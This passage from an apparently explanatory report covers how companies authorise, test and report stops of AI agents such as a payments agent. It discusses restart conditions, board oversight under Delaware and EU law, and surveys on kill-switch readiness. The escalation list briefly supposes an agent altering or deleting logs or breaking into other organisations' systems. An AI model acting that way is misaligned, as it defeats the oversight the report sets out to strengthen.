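The page should give names and phone numbers, and the company should check them whenever the rota changes. A pause should require the employee's own login and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The gateway should record who ordered the pause and why.

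The night rule asks for less evidence because fewer people are available to supply it. Waiting until morning to confirm a fault could cost more than a needless stop. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *L* is the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an eight-hour pause costs $500 in late fees and overtime, and would prevent a $20,000 loss, the daily cap on payments to recently changed accounts. The analyst should pause the agent if the chance of a real fault is above 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. If closing the supplier account would cost $10,000 in lost work, and no smaller stop would prevent the same loss, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The clerk can therefore act on a suspicion, while the CISO needs better evidence before halting several systems. The analyst cannot calculate that chance at three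 in the morning, so the page lists recognisable signs instead.

Those signs have to exist before the agent goes live. In The Free Press Journal's *Who Can Stop An AI-Driven Business Decision* (2026), the consultant Ajay Bhayani advises boards to ask what the company monitors, who monitors it, which threshold applies, and what decision follows a breach, rather than accept a general promise of continuous monitoring.

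The duty analyst must hear about every pause immediately, because the person who orders a stop may not know all its consequences. In July 2013 an oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by air brakes that depended on a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions for its electrical breakers. The brakes lost air pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The stakes are much lower in an accounts department, but a clerk who pauses the agent may not know about its retry job or the payments already scheduled at the bank, so the analyst has to check both.

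### Conditions for restart

A restart should require stronger evidence than a stop. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the fleet's return, and lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez thinks AI governance still lacks this sequence of halt, repair, proof and conditional return.

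Bhayani wants management to validate the model, its data, access, connections and monitoring before an AI system works alone again. He also wants the business owner, not only the technical team, to accept the remaining risk. These steps are sensible after a serious fault, but requiring them after a false alarm would be excessive, and staff would soon learn that pausing the agent means a week of paperwork. If a clerk pauses the agent over a supplier's new account and the supplier confirms the change, the deputy head of finance can record the explanation and restart the agent within minutes.

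After a full stop, the manufacturer might set these conditions:

- Finance has accounted for every payment since the fault began, using the bank's list.
- Staff have fixed the cause, or a tested limit now blocks the same kind of payment.
- The agent has new credentials and handles 200 past invoices correctly.
- The head of finance has accepted the remaining risk in writing, and the CISO has agreed.

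The agent would then go back into use, with a person approving every payment until it has worked without error for an agreed period. If nobody can find the cause, the company can still restart the agent this way, but it should not remove the approvals merely because a week has passed without an error.

Someone also has to plan for the backlog. An eight-hour pause leaves 320 invoices unpaid. Once the agent can pay alone again, it could clear them in about 43 minutes at eight seconds each, but its containment plan cuts its powers if it makes more than 60 payment requests an hour. Because 40 new invoices arrive each hour, it could pay only 20 old ones an hour without crossing that threshold, so catching up would take 16 hours. The head of finance could raise the threshold for the first hour or have clerks pay the urgent invoices, and she should choose before the restart.

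### Protecting the person who stops it

An analyst who halts $100,000 of payments an hour by mistake may expect trouble, even if she had written permission. She has little legal protection. Perez describes new rules in California and Connecticut that protect certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. American workers may also refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. Neither protection covers a manufacturer's analyst who stops a payment run.

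The company therefore has to write the protection itself. It should not discipline anyone, mark them down in a performance review or reduce their bonus for a stop they ordered honestly. It should charge the cost of the stop to the payments agent's budget, not to the department of the person who ordered it. Someone outside finance should review disputed cases, because the head of finance has targets that are harder to meet when the agent is idle. If an outside firm staffs the security desk at night, its contract needs the same protection, because its analysts may otherwise worry that ordering a stop will lose them the customer.

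The protection should not cover lying about the reason for a pause or using it for another purpose, such as delaying payment to a supplier the clerk is quarreling with. Good faith is easier to judge when the person recorded a reason at the time. One sentence is enough, because requiring a full report first would keep her from acting quickly.

### Whether wide authority invites needless stops

If every clerk can pause the agent, some will do so unnecessarily. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and cause falls. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. One English train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

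A company has an advantage over a railway because its employees log in under their own names. It can also make the widely available stop a mild one. One needless $500 pause a month would cost the manufacturer $18,000 over three years, which is less than the $20,000 saved by preventing a single loss of that size in the same period.

Failing to pause a system when necessary may be more common than pausing it needlessly. Perez cites a study of aircraft landings in which pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one. The pilots were trained and had clear authority and a control within reach. Companies should therefore expect some staff to hesitate, and should let clerks practise a pause during drills. If needless pauses become frequent, companies should first find out why. If several clerks react to the same harmless message, the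 message probably needs rewriting. Removing the clerks' authority would also prevent them from pausing the system when a problem is real.

The objection is much stronger where stopping is dangerous. Abruptly halting an agent that controls a furnace, for example, might damage the furnace or injure someone. For such systems, anyone should be able to raise an alarm, but only a trained person on duty should choose how to stop the agent. That person has to be reachable whenever the agent is running. If the company cannot staff the role at night, it should run the agent only by day.

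## What the board should see: live data or tested proof

The one-page delegation for the payments agent gives the job of halting it to clerks, analysts and executives. Directors have no part in it, but the board answers to shareholders if those people fail. Directors therefore need a way to know whether a stop would work, and people disagree about what it should be. Some want directors to have current data on the company's AI systems and an immediate alert when something goes wrong. Others want directors to leave live data to management and ask for proof in the form of independently checked tests of the controls.

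### The case for live data

If directors learn of faults only from their quarterly papers, they will hear of one that starts on a random day about 45 days later, on average. The payments agent can lose $20,000 a day to altered bank details without exceeding its cap, so such a fault could cost $900,000 before the board heard of it.

Kiteworks' *AI Governance in 2026* argues that AI should be a standing item on the board's agenda, because annual reviews are too slow for a technology that changes every month. Kiteworks sells software that controls AI's access to company data, so it gains from more attention to the subject. On the panel organised by McKinsey and the directors' association NACD, Manjula Talreja recalled that the CISO used to show her audit committee a heat map, a chart that colours risks by severity, and said that with AI "those days are gone". The panel's published summary lists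 real-time risk management among four priorities for effective oversight.

None of them asks for a live screen in the boardroom. The weekly or daily risk work that Deneen DeFiore described on the panel is also a job for managers and staff.

A better argument for giving directors live data is that managers write the board papers. A manager whose bonus depends on the payments agent might describe a failed attempt to halt it as a short delay. A director who can see what the duty analyst sees does not have to rely on that description.

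### The case for tested proof

Guy Gecht told the same panel that boards should not manage AI. He wants them to make sure that the company moves fast enough and has clear guardrails where failure is unacceptable. Lawyers call this division of labour the monitoring model, which the law professor Melvin Eisenberg set out in the 1970s. Under this model, executives run the company, while independent directors question them and replace them if necessary.

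A director who tells the duty analyst to leave the payments agent running has made an operating decision and can't easily judge it afterwards. Staff may also start waiting for a director's opinion, which would delay a shutdown.

Directors who watched a live screen for ten minutes a day would see 0.7% of the payments agent's working time, and what they saw might falsely reassure them. Rich Isenberg, the McKinsey partner who moderated the panel, observed that many operations teams consider a system healthy if it is running. By that standard, the screen could show the agent as healthy while it was paying a fraudster.

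Alerts would mean directors didn't have to watch live data, but a company has to choose them carefully. The circuit breaker on payments to recently changed accounts raises a false alarm about every five weeks. If a company had 126 AI systems, each with a breaker like this, and sent every alarm to the board, directors would receive about 25 false alarms a week.

EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) lists controls that directors should ask management to show them within 90 days, with a named executive responsible. These include permission levels for agents, limits on how many changes an agent can make at once, tests of the whole workflow with untrusted content, and a kill switch with a rehearsed incident plan. EY sells advice on such controls, but asking management to "show" them is sensible because a board can watch a rehearsal without running the system.

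Gecht gave the panel an example of how a director can get proof without a data feed. After another company's faulty software update caused a global outage in 2024, he asked the two public company boards he sits on how they could avoid the same thing. His question led to a review of their crisis plans.

### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed much of the law on directors' oversight. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for overseeing significant legal and compliance risks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes Chancellor Allen, who decided the case, as calling a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory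 in corporation law" to win on.

A shareholder who brings a *Caremark* claim sues on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholder must first show that the directors could not decide impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Most *Caremark* claims fail at this point, before trial.

A JD Supra account of an earlier case against Boeing's directors sets out the two ways to establish liability. Either the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Both require bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their duty, so gross negligence is not enough.

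Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case against the company's board proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, even though the company made only ice cream.

The SolarWinds case (2022) arose after hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, reasoning that where no law sets a specific duty, how much effort to spend on preventing crime by outsiders is a business judgement for the board.

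The most recent major ruling came on 13 August 2026, when Zurn (2026) dismissed a second case against Boeing's directors in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, flew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put them back.

The plaintiffs, public pension funds in Ohio and Oklahoma, had obtained Boeing's board papers. They filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings that they said the directors had received and failed to act on. They did not complain that the directors had seen too little. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the company aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

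Zurn found no bad faith. She adopted the defendants' remark that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and held that reports of general risks can be evidence that a reporting system works. Yim, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, draw four tests for a red flag from the ruling. It must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. The directors must have seen it, it must resemble the misconduct that later caused the harm, and it must concern more than routine business risk.

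Other judges have been stricter. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, whose board had allegedly taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while it considered how to replace the revenue. The court held that several weak warnings could together amount to a red flag, and that the delay supported an inference of bad faith.

These rulings partly ease the worry that live data would expose directors to more lawsuits. Boeing's directors received many warnings and still won, but their reports described what management was doing about each problem. A raw feed of alerts would lack those descriptions, and a plaintiff could later search it for the one alert that resembled the accident. A board with access to live data should record who looks at the data, when, and who is responsible for responding. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing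 Caremark Claims* (2026) makes similar general recommendations: assigning responsibility for the most important risks, maintaining a route for escalating them, and recording the board's engagement as it happens.

The Boeing case is also some evidence that physical checks can reveal problems that live data misses. The workers created no record of removing the bolts, so a live feed of the factory's records would not have shown the removal either. An inspector who checked finished work against the records might have caught the problem. Boeing already had one test of this sort for another hazard. Staff deliberately left objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them.

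### Whether an AI failure would qualify

No Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI oversight by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reports that lawyers at Akerman also find no final decision but think earlier cases provide a blueprint.

The main uncertainty is whether a court would treat an AI system's failure as a legal risk or a business risk. If the payments agent sends $600,000 to fraudsters, the company has lost money to crime, as SolarWinds did, and a claim against its directors would probably fail. If the same agent pays a supplier under government sanctions, the company may have broken the law. Directors who had seen clear warnings of such payments and ignored them would be in a much weaker position. An agent that unlawfully rejects job applicants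 would raise the same problem.

It is also unclear when an AI system becomes "mission critical", the phrase the court in the first Boeing case used for airplane safety. A payments agent probably isn't mission critical for a manufacturer, though it might be for a payments company.

Shareholders have begun to bring AI cases elsewhere. A lawsuit in a California federal court accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring signs that the company trained its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The claims are unproven, but the suit alleges lawbreaking, which suits *Caremark* better than a complaint that an agent worked badly. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let investors pursue part of a case claiming that CVS Health misrepresented the effects of its use of AI, according to *CVS Must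 Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* (Varona, 2026). That case concerns the company's statements to investors rather than its directors' monitoring.

### What European law requires of management

EU law states the duties of management more directly. NIS2, the cyber security directive of 2022, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and parts of manufacturing. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve measures against cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Member states must also make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches. Where companies have separate management and supervisory boards, these duties may fall on the executives.

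Under Article 23, an organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A board that waits for its quarterly papers would learn of the incident long after the regulator.

DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. It makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. That body must approve the continuity and audit plans, keep its knowledge up to date, and be told about major incidents, the response to them and any extra controls they require. DORA also requires yearly tests of the systems that support critical or important functions. The testers must be independent but may work for the firm.

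Neither law has separate duties for AI agents, but both cover the computer systems in which agents work. Neither requires companies to give directors a live feed. DORA requires independent tests and prompt reports of serious incidents, which is close to what supporters of tested proof recommend.

### The board terms of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 follows a similar pattern. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

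The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's terms. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and keep them from hacking other systems. It will give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and make sure the company corrects the problems they find.

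Under the accord, the committee therefore receives reports but is not guaranteed live data. The accord's most useful term for other companies is probably the direct line from the external auditor to the directors, which keeps management from being their only source of information.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. One company's auditor might watch a live shutdown while another's only reads the shutdown policy, and both companies could claim to comply. The accord also doesn't bind anyone who only uses AI. A manufacturer could copy its structure but would have to write its own tests.

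### How a CISO brings the matter to the board

In Deloitte's 2026 survey of large enterprises, 49% had a CISO. A company without one has to name another executive for the task. Deloitte thinks CISOs are well placed to explain AI risks to the board but should not be responsible for every business outcome by default. At the manufacturer, the head of finance would answer to directors for the payments agent's losses, and the CISO would answer for whether anyone can stop the agent.

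Who the CISO reports to affects what directors hear. A CISO who reports to the chief information officer may have to criticise a project that her boss sponsored. Reporting to the chief executive or the chief risk officer reduces this conflict, though a chief executive may have promised investors quick results from AI. Whatever the reporting line, the CISO also needs direct access to the chair of the responsible committee, and nobody should be able to dismiss her or cut her pay without that committee's knowledge. Many companies already protect the head of internal audit this way.

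The CISO should have some of her meetings with the committee without other executives. New York Stock Exchange rules already require audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors and the outside auditor. The CISO's private session should be on every agenda, because if she has to ask for one, her colleagues will know something is wrong. Twenty minutes is enough for the directors to ask which stop she trusts least, whether anyone has pressed her to delay a stop, and what management removed from her draft report.

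Delaware law gives some CISOs another reason to speak up. In the McDonald's case (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, normally within their own area of responsibility, and must report serious warnings upward. Whether a CISO counts as an officer depends on the company and her appointment.

She should not be the only person vouching for her own controls, so an internal auditor or outside firm should choose which systems to test and when. The tester should observe the result at the point where harm would occur and send its findings to the committee before management can edit them. If the tester picks 20 of the manufacturer's 126 registered systems at random and all 20 stop properly, the board can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the 126 would fail the same test. This calculation is not valid if management picks the 20.

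### A one-page report

The manufacturer's quarterly board report might look like this. All the figures are invented. An "exception" is temporary permission to run a system without a control that company policy requires.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of AI systems registered | 61% (110 of 180) | 70% (126 of 180) | At least 90% |
| Share of registered systems with a stop tested this quarter | 44% (48 of 110) | 50% (63 of 126) | At least 75% |
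| Median measured stop time | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Worst measured stop time | 26 minutes | 31 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Exceptions past their end date | 4 | 7 | None |
| Critical processes without a fallback | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | None |
| Incidents that outsiders found first | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 | Management explains each one |

Below the table, the page would name the person who checked the figures and state any decision management wants from the board. It would also describe the worst result in words: "In a drill, the payments agent made its last payment 31 minutes after the alert, because of a forgotten retry job. A real fault would have cost about $30,000." Including the cost matters because, according to Isenberg, fewer than a quarter of boards look at cyber security measures related to business impact.

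Deloitte suggests similar measures, including the share of agents with an owner, the time needed to revoke an agent's access, and the number of unresolved exceptions, though each figure on the page can mislead.

The registered share depends on an estimate of how many systems exist. If another search raises that estimate from 180 to 240, the share falls from 70% to 53%, even though the company now knows more. A manager could keep the share high by not searching, so the page should state when the company last searched and what methods it used.

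The tested share gives every system equal weight. Suppose 12 of the 126 registered systems can move money or change critical records, and the company has tested only three of those. The report would still show 50%, so directors should ask for the dangerous systems on a separate line. The 50% also covers only registered systems, and the 63 tested systems are just 35% of the estimated total.

The median doesn't show how long the slowest systems took to stop, and it would still be nine minutes if the worst stop took five hours. The worst time is more useful, but it covers only tested systems and leaves out stops that never worked, unless the company reports them as failures. Directors should also know whether the time was measured to the end of the host program or to the last payment, and whether staff knew about the drill in advance.

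Managers can reduce the number of overdue exceptions from seven to none in an afternoon by changing the exceptions' end dates, so the page should count extensions and give the age of the oldest exception. A rise in the number of exceptions can be good news if an auditor has found some that nobody had recorded.

The fallback figure may include a written plan that no one has tried, or a manual process that needs the same login system as the agent. The company should count a fallback only after staff have used it in a drill. Even then, a one-hour drill may not show whether clerks could keep up the work for a week.

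If outsiders find few of the incidents, the company may be detecting its own faults, or customers may not know whom to tell. The share found by outsiders is also easy to dilute. If staff start recording trivial faults, it could fall from 3 of 8 to 3 of 30, even if they are no better at finding serious ones. With numbers this small, directors would learn more from reading the three cases.

### Events that must reach directors at once

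Some events should not wait for the quarterly page. The manufacturer's CISO might have to phone the committee chair within an hour, and inform the other directors within 24 hours, if any of these occurs:

- A stop fails in a real incident, or takes longer than the board's limit.
- An AI system injures someone, or causes a loss above an amount the board has set.
- An AI system breaks into another organisation's systems, or an attacker takes control of one of the company's own.
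- Someone finds that a person or an agent has altered or deleted the logs.
- The company has to notify a regulator, or has good reason to think that an AI system is breaking the law.
- A critical process halts and its fallback does not work.
- An executive overrules a stop, restarts a system against the CISO's objection, or punishes the person who ordered the stop.

The last event may cause no loss, but it belongs on the list because management is least likely to report it. The CISO and the head of internal audit should each be able to make the call without asking permission.

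The chair needs to hear what happened, whether the system has stopped, and who is in charge. Directors may have to decide whether an executive is too involved to lead the investigation, and they should check that the company meets its deadlines for informing regulators. They do not choose which key to suspend. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident and twice more the following week. Some of its members then joined an inspection of the factory.

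A list like this should produce a few calls to directors a year. If they come every week, the thresholds are too low. If none comes for two years, the company should include one in an unannounced drill.

### What evidence would decide the matter

Supporters of live data mostly want managers to monitor AI continuously and boards to discuss it more often. Supporters of tested proof can accept both, as well as urgent calls to directors. The two sides still disagree about whether directors should be able to look at the live data themselves between those calls.

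Whether the board should see live data or tested proof depends on how far directors can trust what management tells them. If managers often hide or delay bad news, directors need a source that managers do not control. Live data or an independent test can be that source, but the test does not require directors to interpret live data. Live data would be more valuable in a company whose auditors are weak or depend on the executives they check.

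There is little evidence on whether boards should see live data or tested proof. Kiteworks reports that organisations with engaged boards lead others by 26 to 28 points on every measure of AI governance in its survey. But well-run companies may have both engaged boards and good controls, and the survey does not separate boards that watch live data from boards that ask for tests. A live feed probably would not have helped directors in the Knight Capital case, since the faulty trading lasted only about 45 minutes.

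Reviews of past incidents would be more informative. For each one, an investigator could establish when the fault first appeared in the data, when managers knew, when directors knew, and whether telling the board sooner would have changed anything. If managers repeatedly knew for weeks before they told the board, the case for direct access would be much stronger. If managers did not know either, the company needs better monitoring or tests, and a screen for directors would add little.

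A company could also run a two-quarter trial in which it gives the committee read-only access to the live data, records how often directors log in, and counts any instructions they give operating staff. An auditor could plant a few harmless faults, such as a test system with no owner, and compare how many the directors notice with how many the ordinary report and the independent tests reveal. If directors found faults that the tests missed, and left staff to deal with them, the company should keep the access. If they rarely logged in, which seems more likely, it would do better to spend the money on more tests.

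## How many companies can see and stop their AI systems

In 2026, a professional association and several software vendors surveyed companies on whether they can find their AI systems, explain what those systems did, and stop them. All the results rest on what people said about their own employers, and nobody timed how long it took to stop a system.

### The largest poll

ISACA (2026), an international association for people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and published the first results in March. It sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it has some interest in finding companies unprepared, though less than a vendor of control software does.

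More than half of respondents (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Forty-three percent had high confidence in their organisation's ability to explain a serious incident to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or none.

When ISACA also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. The question was about responsibility for harm, so the answers do not show how many companies have decided who has the authority to stop a system.

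The full results of ISACA's survey came out in May. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (ISACA, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Only 12% said their organisation regularly tests such procedures, according to *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don’t have* (Norton, 2026). Norton is vice chair of ISACA's board and CISO of Australia's securities regulator.

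ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) gives separate figures for Europe, from 681 people who answered between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt a system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. Although 42% were confident they could explain an incident, only 11% were completely confident. Even in a random sample of this size, chance could shift a result by about four points, so the European 59% is practically the same as the global 56%.

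ISACA infers from the European answers that in most organisations a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The answers do not establish this, because most respondents did not give a time.

### Surveys by companies that sell controls

Okta, Gravitee and Kiteworks have published more specific figures. Okta sells software for managing identities and access, and Gravitee sells a platform for managing agents. All three companies gain customers if companies feel unprepared. This probably influences which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

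Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 306 CISOs and other senior security executives in six countries, which Okta completed in June with the research firm Apprize360. In a breach, 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Okta's wording leaves unclear whether the 55% includes the 26%, so the total share able to revoke access within hours is either 55% or 81%.

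Okta also reports that companies with mature controls contain agents faster. Half of the "advanced" group said it could revoke access within minutes. But respondents rated their own maturity, and Okta's description of an advanced company includes automated, real-time access controls. Executives who chose that description had already claimed quick control, so their answer about revoking access adds little.

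The lowest figure comes from Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), where only 6% of respondents could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. The research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in October, 600 in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom.

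Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders and found that 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, 63% could not hold agents to their intended purpose, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. These are three different abilities, though articles about AI governance often conflate them. For example, a company that can disconnect an agent from the network has a crude way to stop it, even if it cannot end the agent's program.

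Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) draws on 459 responses that the research firm Centiment collected in the second quarter of 2026. About half came from the EU and the UK, and only 5% from CISOs or vice-presidents of security. The report gives the share of organisations with a kill switch as 30% in its summary but 21% in a later chapter. Kiteworks discloses that AI analysed the data and helped write the report, which may explain the discrepancy. Among organisations with AI in production, 23% had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

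Kiteworks concludes that the gap in kill switches has widened since its forecast, but the two surveys cannot establish that because they had different respondents and measured different things. The first reports whether companies could quickly terminate an agent, while the second counts only a "formal documented capability" to do so. A company that can quickly halt its agents but has no written procedure would therefore be counted only in the first.

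A fourth vendor, Cequence Security, protects applications and agents and worked with the research firm EMA. Its *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 32% of enterprises could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

### Why the numbers differ

The table groups results by what respondents described. Only figures within the same group are directly comparable, and even those come from different kinds of people.

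| Ability | Survey | Who answered | Quickest answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting an AI system | ISACA, worldwide | Over 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals | 32% within 60 minutes | 7% longer; 56% do not know |
| Halting an AI system | ISACA, Europe | 681 people in the same professions | 21% within 30 minutes | 59% do not know |
| Revoking an agent's access | Okta | 306 senior security executives | 26% within minutes | 55% within hours; 5% cannot identify or stop it |
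| Revoking an agent's access | Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders | 6% within an hour | None published |
| Detecting and containing an action | Cequence Security | IT and security leaders | 32% within minutes, automatically | 55% in hours, partly by hand |
| Terminating an agent quickly | Kiteworks, 2025 | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | 40% can | 60% cannot |
| Having a documented kill switch | Kiteworks, 2026 | 459 IT, security and compliance leaders | 30% (or 21%) have one | 70% (or 79%) do not |

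In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their company could halt an AI system, but some of them may work for companies that can do it within an hour. If every respondent who gave a time was right, the share of companies able to halt a system within an hour is at least 32%, and it could be as high as 88% (32 + 56) if all the respondents who did not know work for such companies. The poll is not enough to determine where in that range the true share lies.

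This kind of ignorance is common. Kiteworks found that 49% of its respondents could not name their company's log management platform without asking a colleague, though most of the companies presumably had one. A privacy specialist may never need to know how long it takes to stop an AI system, so her "do not know" may only reflect her role. The same answer would be much more serious from the duty analyst who has to stop a payments agent at night, because she would lose time finding out.

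Revoking an agent's access also may not halt its work, because the agent can continue with a token or session it already holds. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Delinea, in which some organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session. Okta's 26% therefore probably overstates how many companies can stop an agent's actions within minutes.

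Seniority can push the answers in either direction. A CISO is more likely than an auditor to know how access works, but she is also assessing her own work. Respondents may also have pictured different systems, because a question about halting "an AI system" covers both a public chatbot, which can be blocked with one firewall change, and an agent that updates customer records, which may hold several access keys.

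None of this easily explains why only 6% of Gravitee's respondents could revoke an agent's access within an hour, when 58% had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident. If both figures are right, at least 52% have cut off an agent in an emergency but still could not do it within an hour. That is possible if most of them took half a day, but it is hard to reconcile with Okta's figure of 26% within minutes. The press release does not give the question's wording, and a strict version, such as whether the company could always revoke any agent's access within an hour, would produce a low number. The 6% should not be quoted alone until the wording is known.

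Earlier results from the same company suggest that the wording of the question may matter a lot. In February, Gravitee (2026) reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. According to IT Brief UK, the survey covered 750 senior technology staff, such as chief information officers and heads of engineering, at organisations with more than 250 employees. In October, 52% of firms reported an incident. Companies were running more agents by then, so a real fall of 36 points seems unlikely. Much of the difference is probably due to leaving out suspected incidents.

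### When confidence and practice disagree

Survey answers suggest that leaders' confidence in their AI controls is not always reliable. Cequence Security found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% of the same group said they gave agents the least access the task required. These two conditions are nearly the same, so at least 61% of respondents were confident about a limit that, by their own account, their company does not apply.

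The ISACA poll has a similar gap. In it, 32% of respondents said they could halt a system within an hour, and Norton reports that 12% regularly test their procedures. Even if all of that 12% were also in the 32%, the other 20 points, nearly two-thirds of the 32%, came from people whose companies do not test regularly or who do not know whether they do. Their answers are closer to estimates than to measurements.

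Confidence can also change while controls stay the same. Between April and October, the share of Gravitee's respondents who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, while the share of agents that their companies monitored and secured barely moved, from 56% to 57%. The lower confidence may well be more accurate, since many of these leaders had dealt with an incident by then. A board that tracked only its managers' confidence would have seen a sharp drop in preparedness even if the company's controls had not changed.

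### How much companies can see

Kiteworks argues that companies have invested in monitoring AI but not in stopping it. In its 2025 survey, 58% had continuous monitoring and 59% kept a person involved in the agent's work, but only 40% had a kill switch. This would suggest that companies should now spend on kill switches.

Other surveys give less reason to think that companies see their agents well. Okta asked executives how far they agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". Their confidence was about as low for finding agents as for controlling them. Of the executives, 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what the agents can access, and 45% that they could authorise individual actions. Fewer than 30% agreed strongly with any of these statements.

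Much of the difficulty is in telling an agent's activity from a person's, which 68% of organisations cannot clearly do, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Only 17% of Gravitee's respondents gave each agent its own identity, which probably explains part of the problem. Only one in eight of them could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

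A record is also of limited use if nobody reads it in time. In the Delinea survey that Help Net Security describes, about half of the organisations checked AI access against policy in real time, but fewer than one in five noticed their most recent case of out-of-scope access as it happened, and many took a day or longer. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every action an agent takes. At least a fifth of organisations therefore let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything they do.

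These results suggest that the 58% figure for monitoring overstates how closely companies watch their agents. A company can truthfully report that it monitors its agents even if it collects logs from only some of them and reads those logs the following week.

### Whether board attention improves controls

Based on its 2025 survey, Kiteworks calls board engagement the strongest predictor of how well a company governs AI. AI governance was not among the top five topics for 54% of boards. Only 24% of the companies with these boards assessed the impact of their AI systems, compared with 52% of the others. The share that limited agents to their intended purpose was also 26 percentage points lower.

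Boards plausibly cause some of this difference. A director's question can force an executive to take responsibility for a problem and find money for it. But the controls could also be what puts AI on the board's agenda, because a CISO who has built a register and a kill switch has something to show the board.

A third factor could explain both board engagement and stronger controls. In Kiteworks' survey, 80% of boards in professional services were engaged, compared with 29% in government. Among government bodies, 76% lacked kill switches, compared with an average of 60%. These sectors differ in budget, regulation and the age of their computer systems, any of which could affect the controls regardless of board engagement.

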